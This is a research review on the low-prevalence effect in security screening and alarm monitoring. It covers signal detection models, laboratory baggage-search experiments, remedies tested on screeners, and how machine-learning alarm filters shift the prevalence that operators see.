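# The low-prevalence effect in security screening and alarm monitoring, and how machine-learning filters change it

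## What the low-prevalence effect is and how a filter changes prevalence

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner brought it to wide attention in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Airport screeners, radiologists who read mammograms and guards who assess sensor alarms all look for rare targets. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016).

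In some of these jobs, machine-learning software can sort items before a person looks at them. A filter that removes mostly harmless items raises the share of real threats among the rest, which should make the operator more willing to report one. But threats become even rarer among the removed items, and the filter does not help with information that never passes through it, such as a live camera picture. Whether a filter on security alarms helps or hurts the operator depends on the size of these effects and on what the operator still has to watch unaided.

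### The terms

Prevalence is the share of inspected items, such as bags, X-ray images or alarms, that contain a real target. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer reports, and the miss rate is the remainder. A false alarm is a report, by a person or an algorithm, of a target that isn't there. Security staff often also say "false alarm" when an animal or the wind sets off a sensor. That event is called a nuisance alarm, and a guard who dismisses one has made no error.

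Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such judgments, represents the evidence an observer gets from each item as a single number. Items with a target tend to give more evidence than items without one, but the bell-shaped distributions of evidence for the two groups overlap, so some harmless items give more evidence of a target than some dangerous ones. The observer's sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. Raising the criterion leads to more missed targets and fewer false alarms but does not change d'.

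Wolfe warns that "sensitivity" also has a medical meaning, which is the hit rate. A filter's sensitivity is used in this medical sense and is the share of real threats that the filter passes to the operator.

A person searching a cluttered image also has to decide when to stop, weighing the time saved against the risk of stopping too early. The quitting threshold is the point at which the searcher stops and reports that no target is present. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence changed both the criterion and the speed of "absent" answers, but not d' or the time taken to report a target. They concluded that rarity affects two separate settings, one for judging each attended item and one for ending the search. A screener who quits early can miss a knife without ever having looked at it, and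 being more willing to call an ambiguous shape a knife would not prevent that miss.

A quitting threshold cannot directly explain what a guard misses while watching continuous video, because the guard has no separate trials to end. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search*, attribute the effect to the signal strength an item needs before the observer inspects it.

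### What an ideal observer would do

Some of the effect is what a rational observer would do anyway. Let p be the prevalence. The likelihood ratio of an item is the probability of its evidence if a target is present, divided by the probability of the same evidence if none is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item holds a target equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p). Staying silent costs, on average, the chance of a target times the cost of a miss. Reporting costs the chance of no target times the cost of a false alarm. The observer should report whenever silence is the more expensive choice, which rearranges to this rule:

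**Report a target when the likelihood ratio exceeds [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].**

In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) state an equivalent rule in terms of rewards, where the "cost" of an error is the payoff for a right answer minus the payoff for a wrong one. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, the best criterion is their midpoint plus the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d'.

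Suppose an observer has a d' of 2.5 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. At a prevalence of 50%, the right-hand side is 1 and the criterion sits at the midpoint. The observer misses about 11% of targets and makes false alarms on about 11% of harmless items. At a prevalence of 1%, the right-hand side is 99. Its logarithm is 4.6, so the criterion moves up by 1.84 standard deviations, past the average target. With the same d', the observer now misses about 72% of targets and makes false alarms on 0.1% of harmless items.

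Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags hold a target. An observer who keeps the midpoint criterion misses 11 targets and stops about 1,045 innocent passengers, for about 1,056 errors. An observer who shifts the criterion misses 72 targets and stops about 10 innocent passengers, for about 82 errors. Clearing every bag would produce 100 errors, so at this prevalence the most accurate policy is only slightly better than not looking. The value of 2.5 is illustrative, and the 72% miss rate is not a forecast for any real group of screeners.

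The optimal criterion depends as much on how bad each error is as on prevalence. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two fractions in the rule cancel at a prevalence of 1%, the criterion returns to the midpoint, and the miss rate falls back to 11%. For this reason, Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. A screener who shifts toward "no threat" may maximise correct answers but fail the employer, for whom a bomb on an aircraft is far more than 99 times as bad as a needless bag search. Screeners base their own decisions on the consequences they experience on shift, such as the queue or a supervisor's irritation at another stopped bag.

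### How far people behave this way

Human observers do shift their criterion in the direction of the rule. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each of which compared a low prevalence (1–30%) with a medium one (40–60%). Observers were much more conservative when targets were rare. The standardised difference in criterion was 1.80, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. The difference in d' was 0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professional searchers shifted at least as reliably as novices.

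The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign that weak results went unpublished, although the studies also differed considerably in design. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. An alarm operator may go months without a real intrusion, so applying even this large body of work to alarm monitoring is an extrapolation.

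Feedback changes the size of the shift and sometimes its direction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people single dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the share of dots from the blue half dropped, unannounced, from 50% to 10%. Observers who were told after every answer whether they had been right became less willing to call a dot blue, as in the low-prevalence effect, while those given no feedback became more willing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that observers without feedback notice only a long run of "no" answers and may compensate by saying "yes" more often, whereas those with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and cut back on them.

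In visual search itself, the reversal is not reliable. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was 0.97 standardised units larger in studies with trial-by-trial feedback than in studies with none, and they caution that laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the effect in jobs where feedback is scarce. This includes most security jobs, where a guard who dismisses a real intrusion as a fox, for example, may never learn of the mistake.

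### What a filter does to prevalence

Suppose that a filter passes a share s of real threats to the operator and a share f of harmless items. The items that it passes are the flagged stream, and the items that it classifies as harmless are the cleared stream. Of all items, a fraction sp are threats that the filter flags and a fraction f(1 − p) are harmless items that it flags by mistake. The prevalence in each stream follows by division:

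**Flagged prevalence = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]**

**Cleared prevalence = (1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]**

At 1% prevalence, a filter that passes 90% of threats and 10% of harmless items splits 10,000 items as follows. The last column applies the ideal-observer rule to each row, with a d' of 2.5 and equal costs.

| | Items | Threats | Prevalence | Ideal observer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
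| No filter | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 72% |
| Flagged stream | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% | 39% |
| Cleared stream | 8,920 | 10 | 0.11% | 93% |

Even if nobody checks the cleared stream, the operator in this example reports about 55 of the 100 threats, compared with 28 without the filter. The change in criterion adds many more detections than the filter removes by clearing ten threats.

That gain depends entirely on the observer having been too conservative to begin with. Suppose the same observer weighs a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, so that rarity causes no extra misses at 1%. The filter then misses ten threats and the operator misses one or two of the 90 it flags. The total of between 11 and 12 is slightly worse than the 11 the operator would have missed alone. The remaining benefit is that false alarms fall from about 1,045 to about 350. A filter can increase the number of threats found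 by correcting the low-prevalence effect, so it can add little where that effect is weak or absent.

People may also recover less than the ideal observer does. The ideal observer's rule works on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 8.3% covers nearly half the distance from 1% to 50%. Caruso and colleagues instead found a roughly linear relation, in which the criterion shifted by an extra 0.054 units for each additional percentage point between two prevalences. At that rate, the 7.3 points that the filter adds would undo about 0.4 units of a shift that averages 1.80. This inference is loose because their comparisons spanned gaps of 25 to 48 points, but it is a reason to expect a modest gain from a filter that raises the prevalence the operator sees to about 8%.

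The table also rests on the assumption that the operator's d' is the same in every stream. A real filter probably flags the obvious threats along with the harmless items that most resemble threats. The flagged stream may therefore be harder to judge than the raw one, and the threats in the cleared stream may be the ones a person would also find hardest to see.

### Cleared streams and unfiltered channels

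Threats become rarer in the cleared stream, here by a factor of nine. If the software suppresses cleared items, no one judges them and the operator cannot catch the ten threats among them. If cleared items stay open to review, a person has to search 8,920 of them for those ten, in conditions that favour a high criterion and early quitting.

An unfiltered channel is a source of information that never passes through the filter, such as the live cameras a guard watches while software sorts the alarms from a fence. The software does not change how often intruders appear on camera, so prevalence in that channel stays the same. The software can do harm there only by changing what the guard expects.

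Observers' expectations about prevalence can change even when prevalence does not. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and others who falsely told observers that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The observers lowered their criterion and found more of the targets, which were still just as rare. Whether an expectation formed on one task spreads to another is less certain. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches. One kept a prevalence of 50% while the other had 10%, 50% or 90%. The prevalence of the second search affected performance in the first when the two used identical items, but not when the items differed. This is a short conference abstract, and its lowest prevalence was far above that of any alarm station. If the result holds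 more widely, a filter on fence alarms would interfere with live video monitoring mainly where the two tasks look alike, for instance where the guard judges each alarm from a clip shot by the same cameras.

It is also unclear which direction such a spillover would take. A guard used to a flagged stream in which one alarm in twelve is real might become more ready to report something on the live picture. A guard whose software suppresses nearly every alarm might instead conclude that nothing ever happens.

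### Two neighbouring effects

Two other problems also cause alarm operators to miss threats. One is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. It is a difference in detection between early and late in one person's shift at a single prevalence, whereas the low-prevalence effect is a difference between two prevalences at any hour. Lyu and colleagues note that rare signals also raise the miss rate in vigilance tasks, so the two effects can occur together. Wolfe points out that vigilance experiments usually use signals that appear briefly, while a screener's image stays up until the screener moves on. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) applies the same signal detection model to the vigilance decrement, because a falling hit rate alone does not show whether d' or the criterion has changed.

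The cry-wolf effect is distrust of an alarm system that is usually wrong. Operators who have answered hundreds of nuisance alarms respond to the next one slowly or not at all. They doubt the device and may never examine the evidence, whereas in the low-prevalence effect people examine the evidence but either demand too much of it or stop looking too soon. A filter that removes nuisance alarms acts on both effects, because it raises the prevalence of real threats in the flagged stream and makes each alarm more credible. If guards at a site miss fewer intrusions after such a filter is installed, the improvement alone is not enough to determine which effect caused the earlier misses.

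## The laboratory baggage searches that established the effect

The displays in the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. Each showed overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects against visual noise, and observers had to say whether any of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022).

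The observers also gave up sooner. People usually take longer to decide that a display holds no target than to find one, because they have to look through more of it. At 1% prevalence, the observers gave up in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "absent" answers leads people to stop earlier and earlier, until they stop before finding the rare tool that is present.

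People who rarely see a target might miss it because they get little practice at recognising it. To test this explanation, Wolfe and colleagues compared two sets of trials with similar numbers of targets. The first was a run of 4,000 trials at 1% prevalence, with 40 targets, and the second was the first 100 trials at 34% prevalence, with 34 targets. Observers missed 41% of the targets in the long run and 11% in the short one. If lack of practice were the cause, the two miss rates should have been about equal. The comparison does not exclude tiredness or boredom, since 4,000 searches take far longer than 100.

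Another experiment mixed common, rarer and very rare targets in the same session. Observers missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. Early quitting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because observers do not know which kind of target a display holds until they find it, so stopping early should make them miss more of every kind. They must also have looked for the common kind more effectively or accepted it more readily. The result matters for any filter because frequent threats of one kind do not keep an operator from missing a rare kind.

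### The X-ray study and its remedies

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) switched to X-ray images of bags in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Wolfe gives round figures for such a search in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Observers missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 among 1,000 bags.

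In displays of everyday objects, people almost never report a tool that isn't there, and with so few false alarms it is hard to tell a change in the decision criterion from a change in d'. X-rayed bags are harder to read and produce more false alarms, which allowed Wolfe and colleagues to separate the two. They concluded that low prevalence had shifted the criterion and left d' unchanged.

Wolfe and colleagues then tried to undo the shift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists their attempts. Wolfe's group had two people search together, forced observers to slow down, and put several targets in one display. They also had people search for several categories of threat with different prevalences, and added common targets in the hope that these would help people find the rare ones. None of these changes improved detection of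 rare targets.

One remedy did reduce misses. Partway through a long search for rare guns and knives, Wolfe and colleagues inserted a short block in which half of the bags held a weapon. After each answer in this block, the image stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, and a message praised the observer for finding it or pointed out the miss. Outside the block, weapons were rare and observers got no feedback, but they found more of the rare weapons than they did in searches without the block.

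They also raised more false alarms. Peltier and Becker infer that the burst shifted the criterion without making people better at telling weapons from harmless objects. When targets are rare, such a shift can add many more false alarms than hits. Among 1,000 bags with 20 weapons, a ten-point rise in the hit rate finds two more weapons, while a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate stops about ten more harmless bags. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a similar outcome in simulated mammography. Inserting fake targets among the images led participants to find more tumours, but in the second experiment false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. The researchers judged that rate too high for a screening service.

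A recent replication did not have this drawback. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among 11 L-like shapes with slightly offset bars. Each student completed 250 trials at 10% prevalence without feedback, and another 250 such trials with 50 extra feedback trials added. For about half of the students, the extra trials came in a single block at 50% prevalence. For the others, they all contained a target and were scattered through the session. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials with either arrangement, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

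Becker and colleagues interpret this as a gain in sensitivity. But their letters were unambiguous, and a criterion shift is hard to detect in a task that produces so few false alarms. The finding does not show that a burst would not increase false alarms with X-rayed bags, where many harmless objects look suspicious.

From their later experiments, Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra trials help by making targets seem more common. When students searched for two targets, T and O, the benefit for each was proportional to how often it had appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that the students' attention went more readily to items that shared features with the frequent target, but the number of items they inspected and their criterion stayed the same. Feedback was not the main cause of the benefit.

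This conclusion is encouraging for the use of filters, which make real threats more common among flagged items but give operators no feedback. But it also suggests that filters will help most with threats that resemble the ones operators have been seeing.

### Hasty key presses

A person can see a target and still answer "absent". After dozens of identical answers, they may press the usual key before they have finished processing the image. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this possibility by letting people correct their answers.

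Twenty young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, food, clothing and birds. Each display held 3 to 18 non-overlapping objects on a plain white background. A tool appeared in half of the displays in one block of 200, in 10% of another block of 200, and in 2% of a block of 1,000. The observers knew roughly how common tools would be and got no feedback. Only ten of them could press an extra key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer.

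| Share of tools missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction allowed, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction allowed, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, the corrections lowered the miss rate from 27% to 10%. Misses accounted for 94% of all corrections, although the observers had not been told that they were wrong. Observers who couldn't correct themselves also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, because they answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before. They also answered 231 milliseconds faster in the lead-up to a miss than in the lead-up to a hit.

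Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action, and that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct themselves. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The remaining difference between 4% and 10% was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group and 20 rare tools each, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

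Fleck and Mitroff's account, that haste causes the misses, has to explain why the slowing-down remedy tried in 2007 didn't work well. Slowing down should reduce misses if haste causes them, but observers who received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that monitoring their own speed may have distracted observers from the search. They also suggested that observers may have waited before starting to search, which would avoid the penalty without giving them more search time, or that the extra time might have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

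Fleck and Mitroff were also cautious about applying their findings to real jobs. A radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and reads fewer than 100 a day, so is less likely to press a key out of habit than a participant who answers 1,400 times in 80 minutes. Airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, which is closer to the pace of the experiment. They still called the link to baggage screening tenuous, though they recommended that screeners be able to rewind the belt.

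### Simple and difficult searches

Two later studies showed when slips of this kind matter. Rich and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, used much simpler displays than X-rayed bags. In the easiest task, people looked for a horizontal line among vertical ones, which stands out at a glance. In a harder task, they looked for one letter shape among similar ones, which requires searching the display.

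Low prevalence raised the miss rate in both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. When Rich and colleagues made observers wait before answering, the effect disappeared for the lines but remained for the letters. A short wait is enough to prevent an accidental response, but it does not help someone who stops searching before reaching the target.

Rich and colleagues also ran a version in which every display contained a target and people reported which way it was turned. When there were two possible answers and one was rare, people made extra errors on the rare one. When there were four possible answers, the extra errors disappeared. The common answers were now divided among three keys, so pressing any one key was less of a habit. The rare orientation was no harder to see with four keys than with two, so the errors in this task came from repeating one response.

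Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) again used X-rayed luggage in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They made observers slow down and let them correct their answers, but the observers still missed more targets at low prevalence. Feedback seemed to strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues report that the 2009 study closely resembled the 2007 one but gave no feedback after each trial, and the prevalence effect was smaller.

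Peltier and Becker report that they, too, had earlier failed to remove the effect by allowing corrections, and that Mitroff himself later published a study in which the effect appeared. The effect also appeared in a task that required no search through clutter, in which observers judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed more of the mismatched pairs when these made up 10% of all pairs than when they made up half. Letting them correct their answers, rate their certainty or take a second look did not remove the effect.

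Slips are therefore a real cause of misses in fast, easy, repetitive searches, but a minor one in difficult searches. This may be why an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz, which Caruso and colleagues set out to extend, found a smaller prevalence effect for simulated baggage than for simple shapes. An "undo" key is an easy safeguard to add to any screening job, but it doesn't help if the person never recognised the target.

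### The criterion and the quitting threshold

Even if most misses in difficult searches are not slips, they might result from speed. People may answer "absent" faster because they give that answer so often, and this speed may cause more errors. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this explanation with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags held a target. If people rush an answer because they give it often, they should have rushed their "present" answers.

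At 98% prevalence, false alarms rose, as one would expect if observers had become readier to report a target. Their "present" answers were no faster than before, but they became much slower to give the rare "absent" answer. A general habit of rushing the common response cannot explain both results. Observers seemed reluctant to accept that a bag contained no target and kept looking.

In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered the prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time observers took to answer "absent" followed it. This showed that the effect can be reversed within one session, which comparing a block with rare targets to a block with common targets does not show.

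*Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* (2021) describes the resulting model step by step. The searcher attends to an object that resembles the target and uses the decision criterion to judge whether it is the target. If so, the searcher answers "present". If not, the searcher either moves to another object and repeats the judgment or, once the quitting threshold is reached, stops and answers "absent". The searcher can therefore miss a rare target by misjudging it or by quitting before attending to it.

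In the model, people always answer "absent" when their search finds no target. At very high prevalence, however, people report targets in empty displays so often that some of these reports may be educated guesses, made by people who found nothing but know that a target is nearly always there.

Differences between people fit a quitting threshold. Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a T among 24 letter-like shapes. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 0.56 at 50% prevalence to 0.40 at 10%. Students who took longer over their "absent" answers did much better at low prevalence (correlation 0.79). Good performance at high prevalence, a larger visual working memory, better control of attention, steadier vigilance and introversion also predicted success at low prevalence. Together, these five measures accounted for more than half of the variation between students.

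It is harder to show that making a given person search longer would help. Becker and colleagues describe several attempts to enforce a more thorough search. Some researchers used an eye tracker to show people the parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but this did not make their searches more thorough. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe presented half of the objects first and the rest a second later, so that people had fewer to deal with at once, but the low-prevalence effect remained. Such attempts have mostly failed in the laboratory, which is a reason to doubt that a supervisor's order to look harder would help screeners.

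Low prevalence could change behaviour through the long runs of empty displays it produces or through what people expect, and the two are easily confused. People change their criterion and their quitting threshold when a cue before each display indicates how likely a target is, so expectation alone can produce a low-prevalence effect. When a filter is used, an operator's belief about how good the software is may therefore matter, as well as the number of real threats that reach the screen.

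### Targets that people look at and do not report

Besides giving up too soon or pressing the wrong key, searchers can look directly at a target and not recognise it. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) reports four experiments designed to isolate this kind of failure. Observers looked for two categories of target at once, one common and one rare, and half of the trials contained a target. "Present" and "absent" answers were therefore equally frequent, so neither key press could become habitual.

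In the ordinary searches, the researchers tracked the observers' eyes. According to Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, observers took longer to look at rare targets than at common ones, and longer to identify them once they were looking. Sometimes they looked straight at a rare target and did not report it.

Other experiments in the series removed the need to search. Pictures appeared in rapid succession, and people answered only after the sequence ended. A computer controlled the length of each sequence, so nobody could quit early. People still missed rare targets more often than common ones. This is the clearest evidence that the quitting threshold explains only part of the effect, at least when a person has to watch for several kinds of target.

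These results are compatible with a criterion shift, because a person who demands more evidence before accepting an object as a target will sometimes look at the target and reject it. But a stricter criterion alone doesn't explain why people take longer to look at a rare target. This delay suggests that people hold the common target more firmly in mind and that this guides where they look, as Becker and colleagues also found with their T and O targets.

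Dewis and colleagues propose wandering attention as another source of misses and attribute much of the low-prevalence effect to it. In their June 2026 study, they measured how often 60 members of the public let their minds wander while looking for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Wandering attention would account for some of the failures to notice a target in plain view. It also complicates the two-threshold model, because an observer who is thinking about something else has not chosen a stricter criterion or an earlier stopping point. Even 10% prevalence is far above that of most security work.

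### Similarity search

Most of the failed remedies asked people to do the same task more carefully. Taylor and colleagues changed the task in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022) by telling people to pick out the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. This instruction removes the decision about whether to report anything and gives people a reason to compare the items before stopping.

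In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, Taylor and colleagues found strong low-prevalence effects under ordinary instructions but detected none under the similarity instruction, although the displays were identical. People frequently chose the target when one was present.

However, people also choose an item when no target is present. Becker and colleagues point out that in a baggage line this would amount to a false alarm on every harmless bag. Someone still has to decide whether the chosen item is a threat, and Gillies and Kosovicheva tested that step in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. They had people click on the most T-like shape in a display and then say whether it was a true T. The similarity instruction reduced the effect in some circumstances, but the effect returned in the yes-or-no decision. People were less likely to accept a true T when true Ts were rare.

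The same happened with road videos. People clicked on the most hazardous place in a clip and then said whether a driver would need to respond to it. They found the hazards whether these were common or rare, but when hazards were rare they less often said a driver would need to respond.

In this follow-up, participants had already found the hazard and clicked on it, so neither quitting early nor failing to look can explain the effect in their final answers. That leaves the decision criterion as the likeliest cause. An operator who receives a flagged alarm is in a partly similar position if the software marks the suspicious object on the image. The operator may not have to search for the object but still has to judge it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this judgment would be free of the low-prevalence effect. This comparison is an inference, because none of these studies used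 an actual filter.

### Which misses a higher prevalence could prevent

The criterion and the quitting threshold are the most likely to reverse, because both shifted in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment when prevalence rose as well as when it fell. Accidental key presses should also become less common as "present" answers become more frequent. They probably account for little of the problem in difficult searches, and a correction key would fix many of them without any change in prevalence.

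The original experiment also suggests roughly how much a partial increase in prevalence would achieve. Misses fell from 30% at 1% prevalence to 16% at 10% and 7% at 50%. Assuming a normal distribution and constant d', these miss rates place the criterion 0.52, 0.99 and 1.48 standard deviations below the average target. Raising prevalence from 1% to 10% therefore reversed about half of the total criterion shift (0.47 of about 0.95). The same calculation for Fleck and Mitroff's observers who could not correct themselves also gives about half for the step from 2% to 10%.

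These results are close to the ideal observer's logarithmic rule, which predicts 52% for the step from 1% to 10% and 44% for the step from 2% to 10%. A shift proportional to the change in percentage points, like the linear relation that Caruso and colleagues found, would undo less than a fifth in either case. A filter that raises prevalence from 1% to about 10% may therefore help more than the linear relation suggests. The estimate is rough because the experiments were small and because it treats every miss as a result of the criterion, although some were slips or early exits. None of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%, so they don't show what happens when a filter raises it from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

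Changing prevalence cannot prevent misses that also occur when targets are common. In the X-ray search that Wolfe described, observers missed about 20% of threats when half of the bags held one, about half the miss rate at 2% prevalence. Those misses occur because some weapons are hard to tell from harmless objects, and reducing them would require better images, better training or a second source of information.

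A filter could make an operator's attention wander less or more. A busier, more varied stream of flagged items might hold the operator's interest, but the filter also reduces the number of items to judge and may leave long stretches with nothing to do. Dewis and colleagues' comparison of 10% with 50% prevalence cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Failures of guidance depend on the kind of threat. An operator who regularly sees one type of real threat will probably look for it more efficiently, but the experiments with mixed targets give no reason to expect the same for a type that remains rare. For example, a perimeter filter might send the operator many alarms caused by real intruders on foot but hardly any caused by drones, because drones seldom come or the software fails to recognise them. The flagged alarms could then have a high prevalence of real threats overall while the operator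 remained as likely as before to miss a drone.

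## Trained airport screeners and the Airport Scanner game

Most volunteers in these experiments had never worked as screeners and had nothing at stake if they missed a knife. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport checkpoint officers.

The officers judged five sets of X-rayed bags, looking for guns, knives and bombs. In the first three sets, at most 5% of the bags held a threat, and the officers did not learn whether their answers were right. In the fourth set, half the bags held a threat and the officers got feedback. In the fifth set, threats were rare again.

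The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set than in the earlier ones, and they kept some of that improvement in the fifth. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes this as officers getting better at spotting danger. Caruso and colleagues describe it as a lower decision criterion that persisted after threats became rare. With a lower criterion, officers would also stop more harmless bags.

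The fourth set differed from the others in feedback as well as prevalence, so prevalence alone may not explain the improvement. The officers had also practised on three sets by then, and any gain from practice would have carried over to the fifth set.

Other research is mixed on how long such a change would last. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe had 803 people use an online app to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, in blocks of 80 images. The prevalence and feedback in one block continued to affect decisions in the next. But according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, searchers' expectations of target prevalence build up slowly and depend more on long-term history than on recent trials. An officer who has spent years searching bags that almost never contain threats may therefore change less than a new recruit after one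 set of trials in which threats are common. The 2013 study cannot test this, because it included only new officers.

### Officers on duty

Checkpoint work differs from the 2013 test in ways that could raise or lower the miss rate. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, note that screeners often take only about six seconds per search, in a busy place with passengers waiting. This pressure favours early quitting. But screeners can also send a bag for a hand search when its contents overlap too much to rule out a weapon, which should lower their criterion for stopping a bag.

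Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. Without a comparable miss rate for common threats, readers cannot tell how much of this is due to rarity. Hard-to-see weapons, poor images or inadequate training could also produce a high miss rate.

Even the prevalence that officers experience on duty is hard to define. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that airports do this to about 1–4% of images, partly to make threats less rare. An officer who takes the projected weapons for real ones would work at a prevalence similar to that in the rare-threat sets of the 2013 study. But Buser also cites a finding that about a third of the projected images look unrealistic, so officers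 might recognise some of them as fake and still expect almost no real weapons.

In a laboratory experiment, Buser and co-workers had airport screeners inspect X-ray images for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. They varied the prevalence of threats and found the usual low-prevalence effect. Breaks made no difference, and the screeners maintained their detection performance for the full hour, although their readiness to report a threat shifted.

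The researchers then followed screeners at a European airport for four months as they inspected images of passengers' bags for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell over the hour only when they had many images per minute. This field study did not compare high and low prevalence, so the evidence for a prevalence effect in these professionals still comes from the laboratory.

### Measuring a screener's ability

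Buser's experiment also tested how to measure detection ability when prevalence changes. The usual measure, d', assumes that the evidence varies as much among bags with threats as among harmless bags. In X-ray screening, it seems to vary more among bags with threats, perhaps because some threats are obvious and others barely visible. Buser cites several studies in which the standard deviation of the evidence for harmless bags was about 0.6 times that for bags with threats.

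A measure written dₐ allows for this difference. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and r the ratio of the two standard deviations. The function z converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

**dₐ = √[2 / (1 + r²)] × [z(H) − r × z(F)]**

When r is 1, dₐ equals d'. Suppose that, as threats become rarer, a screener's hit rate falls from 88.5% to 73% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 2.3%. With r at 0.6, dₐ is about 2.2 in both cases, so only the criterion has changed. But d' rises from 2.2 to 2.6, which wrongly suggests that the screener has become better at distinguishing threats from harmless items.

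The same error could make a useful filter look harmful. When a filter raises prevalence, operators should lower their criterion, and d' could then fall even if they distinguish threats from harmless items as well as before. Buser concludes that dₐ is a valid measure for X-ray inspection. The value of 0.6 comes from baggage images, so researchers would have to estimate it separately for camera clips or sensor alarms.

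### Recent evidence on professionals and feedback

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) compared how experts and novices distinguished cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues reported that low prevalence made both groups more conservative when they received feedback. Without feedback, it did not significantly change either group's criterion.

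The officers in the 2013 study got no feedback in the rare-threat sets, so the blood-cell result suggests that rarity alone might not have made them less willing to report a threat. Their training may have already taught them to expect few threats. Or they may have learned about their misses from the feedback in the fourth set and become more willing to report a threat. Separating these explanations would require a group of officers who judged the 50% set without feedback.

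Caruso and colleagues found that radiologists and security officers shift their criterion much as novices do when the overall frequency of targets changes. This finding does not show how well professionals find one rare kind of target among many common ones.

### Twenty million bags

Screeners look for many kinds of prohibited items, some much rarer than others. The rarest kinds are difficult to study in a laboratory. An item that appears in one bag in 1,000 would come up, on average, once in a session of 1,000 searches, and researchers cannot reliably estimate a miss rate from a single hit or miss.

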